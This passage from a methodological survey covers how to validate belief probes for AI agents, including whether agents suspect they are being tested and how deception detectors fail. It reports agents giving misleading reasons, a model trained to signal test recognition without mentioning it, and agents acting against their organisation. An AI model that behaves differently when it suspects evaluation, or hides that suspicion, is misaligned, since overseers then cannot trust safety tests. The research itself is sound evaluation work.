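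Li and colleagues turn this into a check that doesn't involve the model. Let $S$ be a group of states with the same correct probe answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in state $s$. The probes are sufficient for that group if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that at least one action is right in all of the states. Comparing the states in pairs isn't enough. If the right actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair has an action in common but the three states together do not.

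The researchers then generated 1,200 states designed so that the probes were sufficient. Each state had an ordered list of four rules, and the first rule whose condition held determined the right action. JEV, a fast commercial model, read the relevant facts from the history almost perfectly, and it always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts. But when choosing from the history alone, it was right 79.1% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 96.8%, while adding a similar amount of irrelevant information lowered it to 75.1%.

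This is good evidence that the probes measured something real, because JEV's answers contained the information it needed for its decisions. It also suggests that JEV did not fully use that information when it first decided.

On ordinary benchmark states, a model's own answers helped much less, adding 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points for most of the fast systems. Those probes tested how well the model had read the history but didn't specify the next step. In the household simulator, giving JEV its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, added 16.3 points, while the facts a planner would need added only 5.3.

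Errors in the reference answers caused some of the apparent mismatches. In 303 household states, two pieces of furniture shared a location in the simulator, and the reference answer named one while the text the agent had read named the other. The four strong systems that the researchers audited gave the answer in the text 98% to 99% of the time and were marked wrong. Some actions were also wrongly marked as errors. When the researchers replayed these actions in the simulators, between 5% and 42% of them turned out to be as good as the listed ones, depending on the system and simulator. Experimenters who compare answers with actions therefore need to check both the reference answers and the lists of correct actions.

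### Stated reasons and written reasoning

Experimenters sometimes ask an agent why it acted, or read its reasoning, to find out which belief led to an action. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, test how well such explanations match a model's pattern of choices. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. The two options differed in four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and neither was better on all four.

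From about 4,800 choices per model and subject, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to each attribute. If $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose drug A is one level better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1.5, and two levels better on durability, which has a weight of 1.0. Efficacy contributes 1.5 to the choice of A and durability contributes 2.0, so the method identifies durability as the main driver.

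The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief": models behave as if they had consistent priorities but can only partly report them. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

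Some of the mismatches are close calls between two attributes. When the two largest contributions were nearly equal, models named a different attribute from the estimated driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% when one contribution was clearly larger. The wording of the question may explain other mismatches. A model that names efficacy in the example may mean that efficacy matters most to it in general, which is true because efficacy has the greater weight. The mismatch would then come from the ambiguity of "most important" rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

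The estimated weights can also be wrong, since they mispredict about a fifth of choices. Freedman and Toni therefore intervened in 314 cases where the weights and the model's report pointed to different attributes. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. This favours the estimate over the report, although the named attribute also mattered in many cases.

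Letting a model reason before it answers may improve its reports, but not always. With reasoning switched on, the named attribute matched the estimated driver more often for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3, in all three subjects. It matched less often for Ministral 3, but that comparison used two separately trained versions of the model.

Written reasoning has an advantage because the agent produces it before acting and without being questioned. But Li and colleagues point out, citing earlier research, that a written explanation need not reflect the computation that led to an answer. The same caution applies to the agreement between answers and next thoughts in the household study of belief inertia. To test whether a belief affected an action, an experimenter has to change the relevant fact and see whether the action changes, as Freedman and Toni did with attributes.

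### Role-playing agents that misjudge their own behaviour

Models that play characters can also be inconsistent between what they say about a character and what they do when playing it. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in the Trust Game. The first player receives \$10 and sends some of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models, which are now old, how attributes such as age and education affect the amount people send. They then had each model play 50 characters as the first player.

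These beliefs are about the behaviour of simulated people, not the state of an environment, but the comparison raises the same problem. For each attribute, the researchers ranked the groups by how much the model expected them to send and by how much they sent in the game. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order, the median agreement for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.5, whichever way the researchers asked.

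For individual attributes, the form of the question could determine the result. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to rank age groups by how trusting they were, its ranking was the exact reverse of the one in the game, a score of −1. Adding the rules of the game to the question raised the score to 0.8, and asking for dollar amounts raised it to 1. An experimenter who used only the first question would have reported that the model's beliefs completely contradicted its behaviour.

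But when the question was about dollars, all three models greatly overstated how much of the variation in giving depends on a character's openness to experience. Their estimates were off by 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.13 for the questions about trust. So no single wording gave the best match between belief and behaviour, and the result also depended on which measure the experimenter chose. The rankings are also rather coarse. Citizenship has only two groups, so its score can only be 1 or −1, and with 50 characters a chance difference could reverse it.

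Mannekote and colleagues also put the model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. Agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B version, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma 2. The rise doesn't validate the original reports, because a model can follow any text it has just read.

### When preferences or planning cause the mismatch

In all these comparisons, a mismatch may have nothing to do with the probe. An agent that believes a door is probably locked may still try the handle, because trying takes little effort. Another may know where everything is and plan its route badly. Li and colleagues found a case of the first kind in GPT-6.1, which was the most accurate system overall but did poorly on customer service. When the listed action was a tool call, usually one the user had just approved, the model wrote to the user instead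 in 16.7% of cases. The scoring counted this caution as an error, although the model may have understood the situation correctly.

The independence test answers much of this objection because it doesn't assume any particular preferences. A cautious model might diagnose a condition only when its belief is above 0.9, and a bold one whenever it is above 0.2. In either case, among patients with the same stated probability, the model should diagnose ill and healthy ones equally often. Random planning mistakes don't make a model fail the test either, because they make its actions less informative about the truth.

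The answer is incomplete, though, because a preference can depend on the evidence. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of a disease, but also prefers to treat older patients. Among patients with the same stated probability, those it treats will be older, and therefore ill more often, than those it doesn't. The model will fail the test even though it reported its belief honestly. Yamin and colleagues accept this and count the extra information as part of the belief, because no observer could distinguish such a preference from a belief about the disease.

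In simple right-or-wrong comparisons, right answers followed by wrong actions, like the three wall collisions in the grid world, are weak evidence against a probe, because poor planning and odd preferences can also produce them. Wrong answers followed by right actions are stronger evidence against it if they recur across many states, because bad planning rarely produces the right action. The agent may not have needed the fact, but the question or the answer key may also be at fault. The key was wrong in the household states with two pieces of furniture in one place.

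### Activation probes as a second instrument

Early activation probes were unreliable, although they require neither a new answer nor an action. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two methods of reading truth from a model's activations and found that they failed to generalize in basic ways. A classifier trained on statements like "Paris is in France" could fail on negated ones like "Paris is not in France", which suggests that it had learned something other than truth.

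Later classifiers, trained on more varied statements, transfer better to new material. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses one to find out whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to believe what the figure believed. A model in the role of Darwin, for example, may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. The study covers 15 characters, and it places each statement on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. As a check on behaviour, the researchers had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B:

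| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful material that makes a model misbehave more widely | 0.28 | 56% |

(The last row uses different false statements, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.)

In the first row, the two measures agree. The model spoke convincingly in character, but the classifier still labeled the claims as false based on its activations, and the model usually gave them up when challenged. An experimenter who relied on its answers alone would have concluded that it held many false beliefs. The second and third rows are harder to interpret because models that were about equally resistant to challenge differed greatly in their activations. Longer character training may have taught the model to defend claims it didn't believe,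 or the classifier may have missed part of the change.

The researchers also compared the measures statement by statement for the characters. A model stood by about 7% of claims whose activation score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. This gives some support to both measures, since one comes from activations and the other from behaviour. But the correlation was only 0.21, so neither measure can replace the other.

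The experiment also shows that an activation probe can easily mislead. The researchers trained the original classifier on plain statements and applied it to statements in a chat format. In one of Llama's later layers (the successive stages of its computation), the classifier scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a false one 92% of the time, but in some middle layers it did no better than chance. An experimenter who read one of those middle layers could have concluded that the model had no view on whether the claims were true.

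Training a model can also change which direction in its activations separates true from false. The researchers compared the directions before and after training using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was about 0.58 after training on harmful material and 0.40 after longer character training, so they trained new classifiers for the altered models. If a developer fine-tunes an agent and keeps using the old activation probe, a change in the probe's readings may reflect this change in direction instead of a change in belief.

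*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested published deception classifiers on harmless falsehoods. In different tests, the model was sarcastic, played a game that allowed only wrong answers, took the role of a medieval peasant who didn't know modern facts, or translated or recited a deceptive line it was given. The classifiers often wrongly flagged these statements as deceptive. An experimenter who used one to check an agent's reports might therefore conclude that an honest agent with an unusual persona was hiding its beliefs.

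The way an experimenter trains the classifier can contribute to this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a classifier that compares a model's activations for "Yes" and "No" in reply to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers used the opposite direction to the one they would have expected, because their results favoured it. That direction might not work for another model or setting. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) includes two controls that would also be useful for belief probes. It tests classifiers on honest and deceptive replies in eight styles, such as pirate talk and formal prose. It also compares them with a simple program that sees only the words of the reply. If that program does equally well, the activations have added nothing to what the text reveals.

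A classifier can be highly accurate without measuring belief. Yamin and colleagues note that most such classifiers learn from examples labelled by researchers, so their output includes information from outside the model. A classifier trained to detect whether a door is locked may combine information in the activations that the agent never combines. It would then predict the true state of the door better than the agent can, and wherever its prediction differed from the agent's answer, the agent would seem to know something it hadn't reported.

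### When an answer and an activation probe disagree

Suppose an agent answers that the door is open, while an activation probe indicates that it represents the door as shut. The disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong, so it doesn't justify treating the activations as what the agent really believes and the answer as a mistake or a lie.

Let $r$ be the probability that the answer matches the agent's belief, and let $v$ be the same probability for the activation probe. If the belief is either "open" or "shut" and the errors are independent, the two will disagree with probability

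$$r(1-v) + v(1-r).$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $v = 0.8$, they disagree in 26% of cases, and the answer is correct in 69% of those disagreements. With the values swapped, they still disagree in 26% of cases, but the answer is correct in only 31% of the disagreements. The disagreement rate therefore doesn't indicate which instrument is better, and collecting more cases would only measure that rate more precisely.

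The calculation also assumes that both instruments measure the same thing at the same time, but often they don't, as in the grid world. If the agent first noticed the shut door when someone asked about it, a probe of its earlier activations can differ from its answer even though each correctly reflects what the agent believed at the time.

Agreement between an answer and a probe is only slightly more informative. If their errors are independent, an answer that is right 90% of the time and a probe that is right 80% of the time will both be wrong in only 2% of cases. But a misleading sentence in the agent's history could affect both and make them indicate the same false belief.

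One way to find out whether the question or the activation probe is at fault is to test both when there is little doubt about what the agent believes. In a told-state control, for example, the experimenter tells the agent that the door is shut. If the agent answers "shut" but the probe still indicates "open", the probe is more likely to be wrong. Another way is to alter the activations along the direction that the probe reads and check whether the agent then behaves as if the door were open. If its behaviour doesn't change, the probe may be detecting information that the agent doesn't use in its decisions.

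## Asking agents whether they are being tested

Most belief probes concern a fact inside the environment, such as which box a key is in. Safety researchers also want to know whether an agent believes the environment itself is a test, a simulation, or a real workplace with real people in it. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. It also matters if agents mistake a real environment for a simulation. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about agents acting on the real internet that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that the people involved were real.

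Evaluators already base decisions on measurements of whether a model believes it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable and declined to judge whether the model was misaligned.

### What "real" and "test" refer to

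An agent in a simulation can answer a question about reality by describing either the simulation or the outside world. If it is asked "Is the key really in the blue box?", the correct answer is "yes" for the simulation and "no" for the outside world, where neither the key nor the box exists.

The two readings are harder to separate when the story contains AI. In *Trilemma*, every employee of a simulated company has an AI assistant that reads and writes the employee's messages. An agent that reasons "Alice's messages are sent by another AI agent" has understood its workplace correctly and may not suspect a test. If an experimenter asked it "Are you talking to real people?", it could reasonably answer "no", and the experimenter would wrongly record that the agent suspected a test.

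The word "test" is also ambiguous. An agent that answers yes to "Is this a test?" may mean that the prompt looks like an exam question, or that it suspects someone is checking its conduct. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted two similar kinds of remark in the reasoning of the model Qwen3.5-27B. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model remarked in 34.5% of cases that the prompt looked like a test question, but never that someone intended to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it made the first kind of remark in 0.5% of cases and the second in 14.0%.

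Nor is "deployed" a safe opposite of "tested". Donnelly and colleagues trained the same model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it believed that it was being evaluated. They then put different statements about the situation into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. These are the shares of replies that contained the sign:

| Prompts | No statement | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" | "Evaluation" |
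|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 62.1% |

On the exam questions, telling the model that it was deployed made almost no difference, while telling it that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the sign. Donnelly and colleagues explain that a developer can evaluate a deployed model. "Test" and "deployment" are therefore not a complement pair, and a question that offers only those two answers needs a "both" option.

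A more specific question avoids part of this problem. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for the probability that "at least one" of their counterparts was a real human interacting with them in real time, rather than a simulated agent. This wording makes clear what "real" excludes, but the answer depends on how many counterparts there are. If an agent gives each of 32 counterparts an independent 5% chance of being human, it should answer $1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$, even though it thinks each one is very likely simulated. A low answer also doesn't imply that the agent suspects a test, because many real services involve only software.

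### What the question gives away

An agent that has never thought about tests will start to do so when someone asks whether this is one. The question may also count as evidence. Experimenters ask it much more often than ordinary users do, so a well-informed agent should become more suspicious when it reads it. Let $T$ stand for a test, $R$ for real use and $Q$ for the arrival of the question. Then

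$$\frac{P(T\mid Q)}{P(R\mid Q)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(Q\mid T)}{P(Q\mid R)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a 30% probability to being in a test, and that agents are asked about this in 20% of tests but only 0.5% of real conversations. Being asked therefore raises the odds from $0.3/0.7$ to about 17 to 1, so the agent should now answer 94%. That answer is honest and well reasoned, but it greatly overstates how much the agent suspected a test while it was working.

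The experimenter could ask the agent what it thought before it was questioned, but the agent may have had no earlier view to report, as in the guessing game with the secret value.

A study that contains only tests can't detect the effect of the question, because an agent that always answers "test" gets a perfect score. The experimenter also needs real conversations that end with the same question. If the question makes agents suspicious, they will wrongly answer "test" in those conversations. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) includes both kinds of transcript. Donnelly and colleagues summarize its result as showing that frontier models, when asked, can tell evaluation from deployment with accuracy well above chance.

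This shows that the agent can answer correctly, but it doesn't show what the agent had recognized during the run. The same is true of the reports about walls in the grid world, and Donnelly and colleagues raise this objection to all such questions.

The reference answers are also less certain than those for questions about a key in a box. Real users sometimes try to trick a model into breaking its rules, which is effectively a test. Qwen3.5-27B's outputs mentioned an intention to evaluate it in 9.5% of the WildChat conversations, and some of those mentions may have been correct. Conversely, the reference answer for a benchmark item labels it as a test even if nothing in the item reveals this.

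### Coding remarks that nobody asked for

Researchers can avoid the leading question by looking for signs of suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, without intervening in the run. They usually have an LLM judge read the reasoning, and it usually finds few signs. Heidari and colleagues had six open models answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each. Their judge scored each answer from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (behaviour adapted to the test), and at least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. For 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a judge flagged fewer than 5% of answers in every condition.

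Such rates depend heavily on the coder's threshold. For the model Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of the answers in Heidari and colleagues' study scored above 0, but nearly all of these scored 1, which means "weak or ambiguous". Only 0.13% scored 2 or 3. The judge also had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt, so a different instruction could have raised the 6.1% figure without any change in the model.

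*Trilemma* shows how much work a careful coding scheme requires. Five agents have to staff two projects for their employees in a simulated Slack workspace. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employee refuses to work with a certain colleague, and the agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Taraz and colleagues ran this scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, which gave them the reasoning of 350 agents. They coded it in three stages:

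1. An awareness judge reads an agent's reasoning and decides whether any of it steps outside the story. Clear and ambiguous cases both go on to the next stage.
2. An inventory judge lists every sentence that seems to do so and labels what it is about. A sentence may concern the purpose of the scenario, whether the people are real, or how the environment runs, or it may just call the situation a test.
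3. A third judge rereads each sentence with 800 characters of context on either side. The prompt tells this judge what is true inside the story, for instance that every employee has an AI assistant. The judge then decides whether the sentence really treats the world as constructed.

All three judges see the reasoning but not the messages or actions, so an agent's behaviour cannot influence its label. The third stage removed most of the sentences:

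| What the sentence is about | Sentences listed | Treat the world as constructed |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the scenario | 864 | 811 (94%) |
| Naming the situation as a test or simulation | 86 | 55 (64%) |
| Whether the people and the world are real | 385 | 137 (36%) |
| How the environment runs | 2,702 | 537 (20%) |

(Some sentences fall into more than one row.)

Many of the removed sentences accurately described how an assistant operates, such as "I'm event-driven", meaning that it runs when new messages arrive. Sentences about the purpose of the scenario were much more reliable signs that an agent thought it was being tested. One agent wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly."

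Taraz and colleagues also separate suspecting a test from noticing a simulation. An agent that remarks on a clock that moves forward with every tool call has noticed that the environment is simulated, but it may not have concluded that someone made up the people or the conflict to see what it would do. By this standard, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) suspected an evaluation, and another 38 (11%) noticed only the simulation. The first judge alone had flagged 140 (40%).

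The researchers then manually checked the agents whose label depended on only one or two sentences, and overrode three of the third judge's decisions. In one example, an agent had written about a "test", but its next sentence showed that it meant a test by its own employee.

This coding still has weaknesses. A single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did all three stages, once each. The later stages covered only the agents that the first judge had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not recover missed remarks. The coding also needs the full reasoning, which the makers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't release, so Taraz and colleagues could not apply it to the runs with those two models.

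The share of suspicious agents, 26% overall, also differed sharply between models. Two DeepSeek models suspected an evaluation in 68% and 74% of cases and account for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents. No other model exceeded 18%. Six of the nine suspicious Qwen3.8 Flash agents were counted as suspicious only because they had blamed an odd message or timestamp on the simulation.

### When the two measures disagree

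The UK AI Security Institute measured suspicion in both ways for two versions of Claude. Donnelly and colleagues report the figures from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned an evaluation without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

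An evaluator would conclude that the newer model suspects tests more often from the first row alone, but less often from the second row alone. Opus 4.6 may recognize tests while it works and not mention them. It may also be better at working out the answer when asked, without having thought about it before.

A third possibility is that Opus 4.6 has become more likely to call any conversation a test. To rule this out, an evaluator needs to know how often each model calls real conversations tests. If Opus 4.5 had done so 2% of the time and Opus 4.6 had done so 35% of the time, the gap between the rate on tests and the rate on real conversations would be 10.5 points for both models.

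The model with the section sign shows that a model can signal that it recognizes a test without saying so. After further training to keep remarks about evaluations out of its reasoning, it mentioned a test question in 17.0% of its MMLU answers but added the sign to 99.7%. Donnelly and colleagues produced this difference deliberately, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary models recognize a test without mentioning it.

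The sign is also a limited measure of belief. It tracked cues that make a prompt look like an exam question, but not remarks that someone intended to evaluate the model. In a set of scenarios designed to provoke harmful behaviour by agents, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. That statement works like a told-state control, which the sign fails, so its absence from such scenarios doesn't show what the model believed. Activation probes don't resolve this, because none of the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could predict the sign reliably.

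Researchers often treat the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on how many agents suspect a test, because some agents don't write their suspicion down. This is correct only if the coder makes few false alarms, and in *Trilemma* the first judge's figure was well above the final one. The prompted rate is not an upper bound, because an agent that suspected a test may deny it when asked. Publishing both rates, along with the false-alarm rate for each on real conversations, helps readers judge how much asking or not asking affected the result.

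### Sorting runs by stated suspicion

After labelling each run, researchers often compare behaviour between runs in which the agent suspected a test and runs in which it did not. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on agentic misalignment, which examined whether models would act against the organization they worked for, grouped runs by whether the model had stated that the scenario was real. Such a comparison can suggest that a belief affects behaviour, but the researchers didn't control which agents held the belief, so whatever made an agent voice a suspicion may also have changed its behaviour.

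In this invented example, two models each complete 100 runs, and suspicion has no effect on either:

| | Suspicious runs with deception | Other runs with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Model B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both models | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The combined figures show a gap of 24 points only because the model that deceives more also voices suspicion more.

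*Trilemma* found a milder version of this. Among the agents of the two employees with a secret, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation (83%) gave a false or misleading reason, compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). But 31 of those 41 agents came from the two DeepSeek models. In one model, 15 of 16 suspicious agents deceived, compared with 3 of 4 others. In the other, 11 of 15 suspicious agents deceived, compared with 4 of 5 others, so the difference went the other way. Taraz and colleagues conclude that most of the small overall gap comes from the mix of models, though with so few suspicious agents they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

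Comparing runs of a single model removes this problem but not the others. An implausible detail in the story may make an agent suspicious and also give it an excuse. A longer chain of reasoning gives the agent more chances to mention a test and to reconsider a bad plan. The agent may also decide what to do first and then write "this is probably a test anyway" to justify it, which is the reverse of the order the researcher assumes.

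Excluding runs flagged for suspicion creates a similar problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* excluded them to check whether suspicion explained a gap between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool. The gap remained, and for Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. That counts against suspicion as the only explanation. But the judge had flagged more runs with user cues (2.7% on average) than with tool cues (0.9%), so the exclusion affected the two groups unequally. The paper warns that selection effects and judge errors remain possible.

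Donnelly and colleagues summarize several attempts to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested, which had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about evaluations in a model's chain of thought changed its rate of covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

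Editing the text may not change the model's belief. The model may disbelieve a sentence about being evaluated, or take it as a hint to behave well. Researchers therefore need a separate check that the edit changed the belief. Donnelly and colleagues' statement about deployment would have failed such a check on the exam questions, where the model still added its sign to 98.3% of replies.

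## How to validate a probe before relying on it

An experimenter can catch most of these faults before the main run with eight checks, which take a few hundred short model calls and some hours of reading. Researchers have published most of the checks separately, but running all eight on one belief probe, in the order below, is not an established method. The recommendation to do so is inferred from the evidence.

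| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the proposition, time and perspective | an undecided aim | a question that doesn't match the aim |
| 2. Compute the reference answer from the log | labelling mistakes, and facts the agent never saw | a wrong definition in the program |
| 3. Have people and models explain the question | a second reading | a misreading that nobody mentions |
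| 4. Tell the agent the fact, then ask (told-state control) | wording, format or marking that turns a known fact into an error | faults that appear only in long histories |
| 5. Ask with no context | response bias | bias that changes with the context |
| 6. Add paraphrases and a complement pair | answers that depend on phrasing | a misreading common to all the versions |
| 7. Audit the marking | errors by the parser, judge or key | errors too rare for the sample |
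| 8. Freeze the wording and key | later changes to either | faults already present |

This invented example applies the steps to one probe. An agent books Room 4 for an employee, Priya, for 3 pm on Tuesday. In half of the runs, a manager later cancels her booking and gives the room to Daniel, and the calendar tool sends the agent a notice. The experimenter wants to know whether agents take in the cancellation and drafts the question "Is Room 4 booked for 3 pm on Tuesday?"

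### The proposition and the record

For step 1, the experimenter writes, "At the end of the run, Priya has Room 4 for 3 pm on Tuesday, judging by everything the agent has seen." This wording specifies the time and makes clear that the question is about the agent's conclusion, not Priya's. Okcu and colleagues put such details in the question itself.

For step 2, a program reads the calendar log and returns "yes" if the booking stands and "no" if the manager cancelled it. It also checks whether the cancellation notice reached the agent. In 3 of 50 pilot runs with a cancellation, the notice arrived after the agent's last turn, so the agent's evidence still supported "yes". The experimenter excludes such runs and writes the rule down.

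One study shows why this second check matters. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small open models that carry out simple office requests. In 45–67% of episodes, an agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. The software had left the agent's first question out of its context, so the agent appeared to be ignoring the answer. When the researchers put the question back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they tested.

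Survey researchers call this kind of comparison a record check. They compare what people report, such as whether they voted, with official records. This measures how often the answers are wrong but not why. Someone who wrongly claims to have voted may have misremembered, thought of a different election or wanted to look like a good citizen. A simulator's log is usually more dependable than an official record, which can be wrong or belong to someone else with the same name.

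### Asking readers what the question means

Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to look for misunderstandings, asking a few people how they arrived at their answers. *What do you think it means?*, a guide for researchers who study how health services adopt new practices, describes two techniques. Interviewers can have people think aloud as they answer, or ask follow-up questions about how they understood the question, recalled the facts, judged them and chose a response. *Using cognitive interviewing to bridge the intent‐interpretation gap*, a study of nutrition surveys in India, followed each of 25 survey questions with four or five follow-up questions, such as "Can you tell me what I have just asked you?" *Cognitive Interviewing to Improve Infant and Young Child Dietary Assessments* reports that interviewers for a dietary survey in Nepal asked people what they thought a particular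 word meant.

An experimenter can ask colleagues and the model the same follow-up questions, questioning the model in a copy of its context so that the explanation doesn't affect the run. There is a precedent for testing with people in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026), where ten people played the same text game as the models to establish that its scenarios were unambiguous. Interviewing models extends survey practice but provides weaker evidence, because a model's account of how it read a question may not match how it reached its answer.

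Interviews might have caught a misreading in *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to pressure. Simulated users pushed seven models to change their answers. The researchers then asked each model to restate its final answer, followed by "Did my previous message change your answer?" They meant the user's disagreement, but some models took "my previous message" to be the request to restate the answer, and correctly replied that it had changed nothing. The researchers scored these replies as denials of the user's influence.

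In the Room 4 example, the experimenter shows five colleagues and ten copies of the model the draft question and a run in which Priya's booking stands, but no run with a cancellation. All 15 say the question asks whether Priya has the room.

### The told-state control

For step 4, the experimenter states the fact in a short context and then asks the question in the same format and marking as in the main run. In one version, Priya's booking stands, and in the other, the manager has cancelled it and given the room to Daniel. The experimenter runs each version 100 times with different names, rooms and times.

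| Question | Correct when the booking stands | Correct when the manager cancelled it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Room 4 booked for 3 pm on Tuesday?" | 100 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| "Does Priya still have Room 4 for 3 pm on Tuesday?" | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The draft question fails badly in the second version. The other 62 agents correctly answered "yes" because Daniel has booked the room. The repaired question names the person whose booking matters. The experimenter tests it on 200 new contexts, because wording adjusted to fit one set may not work on another.

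Without this control, the main run would have shown a large false effect. Suppose 89% of agents that see the cancellation understand that Priya has lost the room, and 38% of those read the draft as intended. Then only about $0.89 \times 0.38 = 34\%$ of the agents that see the cancellation would give the answer marked correct.

A control can also fail because of the parser or a weak model, so the experimenter has to read the failed replies before changing anything. The statement should use different words from the question, or the agent can answer by matching phrases. The control is worth repeating with the statement added to the end of saved contexts from real runs, because a short context is easier than a real one.

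Published experiments have included close variants of this control. For example, *Seeing Isn't Believing* added a description of the true state to agents' histories. The items Nguyen and Salim studied are told-state tests because the user states the belief just before asking about it.

Basta and colleagues used a similar test to decide which results to keep. In their second experiment, a customer-support agent could change an account's email address only if a system note said that the user had passed verification. They kept a scenario for a model only if the model followed the note correctly when nobody was pressuring it. Ministral 3 8B failed this test in all 30 scenarios, so the researchers couldn't attribute its later mistakes to pressure and reported its results separately.

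### How many control runs are enough

A perfect score in 100 control runs doesn't prove that the probe never fails. If the probe fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

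| Control runs, all without failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Two failures in 100 runs would raise the limit to about 6%. The acceptable limit depends on the size of the effect under study. A 3% failure rate in one condition hardly matters if the conditions differ by 40 percentage points, but it could account for all of a 2-point difference.

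The runs also have to differ, because asking about one context 100 times tests little more than that context. Ackerman presented each of 26 scenarios to the models ten times and varied the objects and containers at random, which is a better control design.

The limit applies only to the condition in which the experimenter ran the control. The draft question about Room 4 scored 100 out of 100 when the booking was still in place, so an experimenter who tested only that condition would have approved it. Spreading 100 runs over ten conditions doesn't help much, because ten runs without a failure in one condition are compatible with a failure rate of 26% in that condition.

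An experimenter can make the controls compulsory so that nobody skips a condition. Zavattari and colleagues did this for activation probes. They reported every result alongside the same classifier trained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. They also trained a simpler classifier that saw only features of the prompt's text. On one model, this simpler classifier ranked cases correctly 93% to 99% of the time, nearly as well as the activation probes, so the researchers didn't treat the probes' accuracy as a finding. They also blocked data collection if separate software checks failed. For a belief probe, the analysis program could similarly print a false-belief rate only for conditions that have a told-state result.

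### The no-context control

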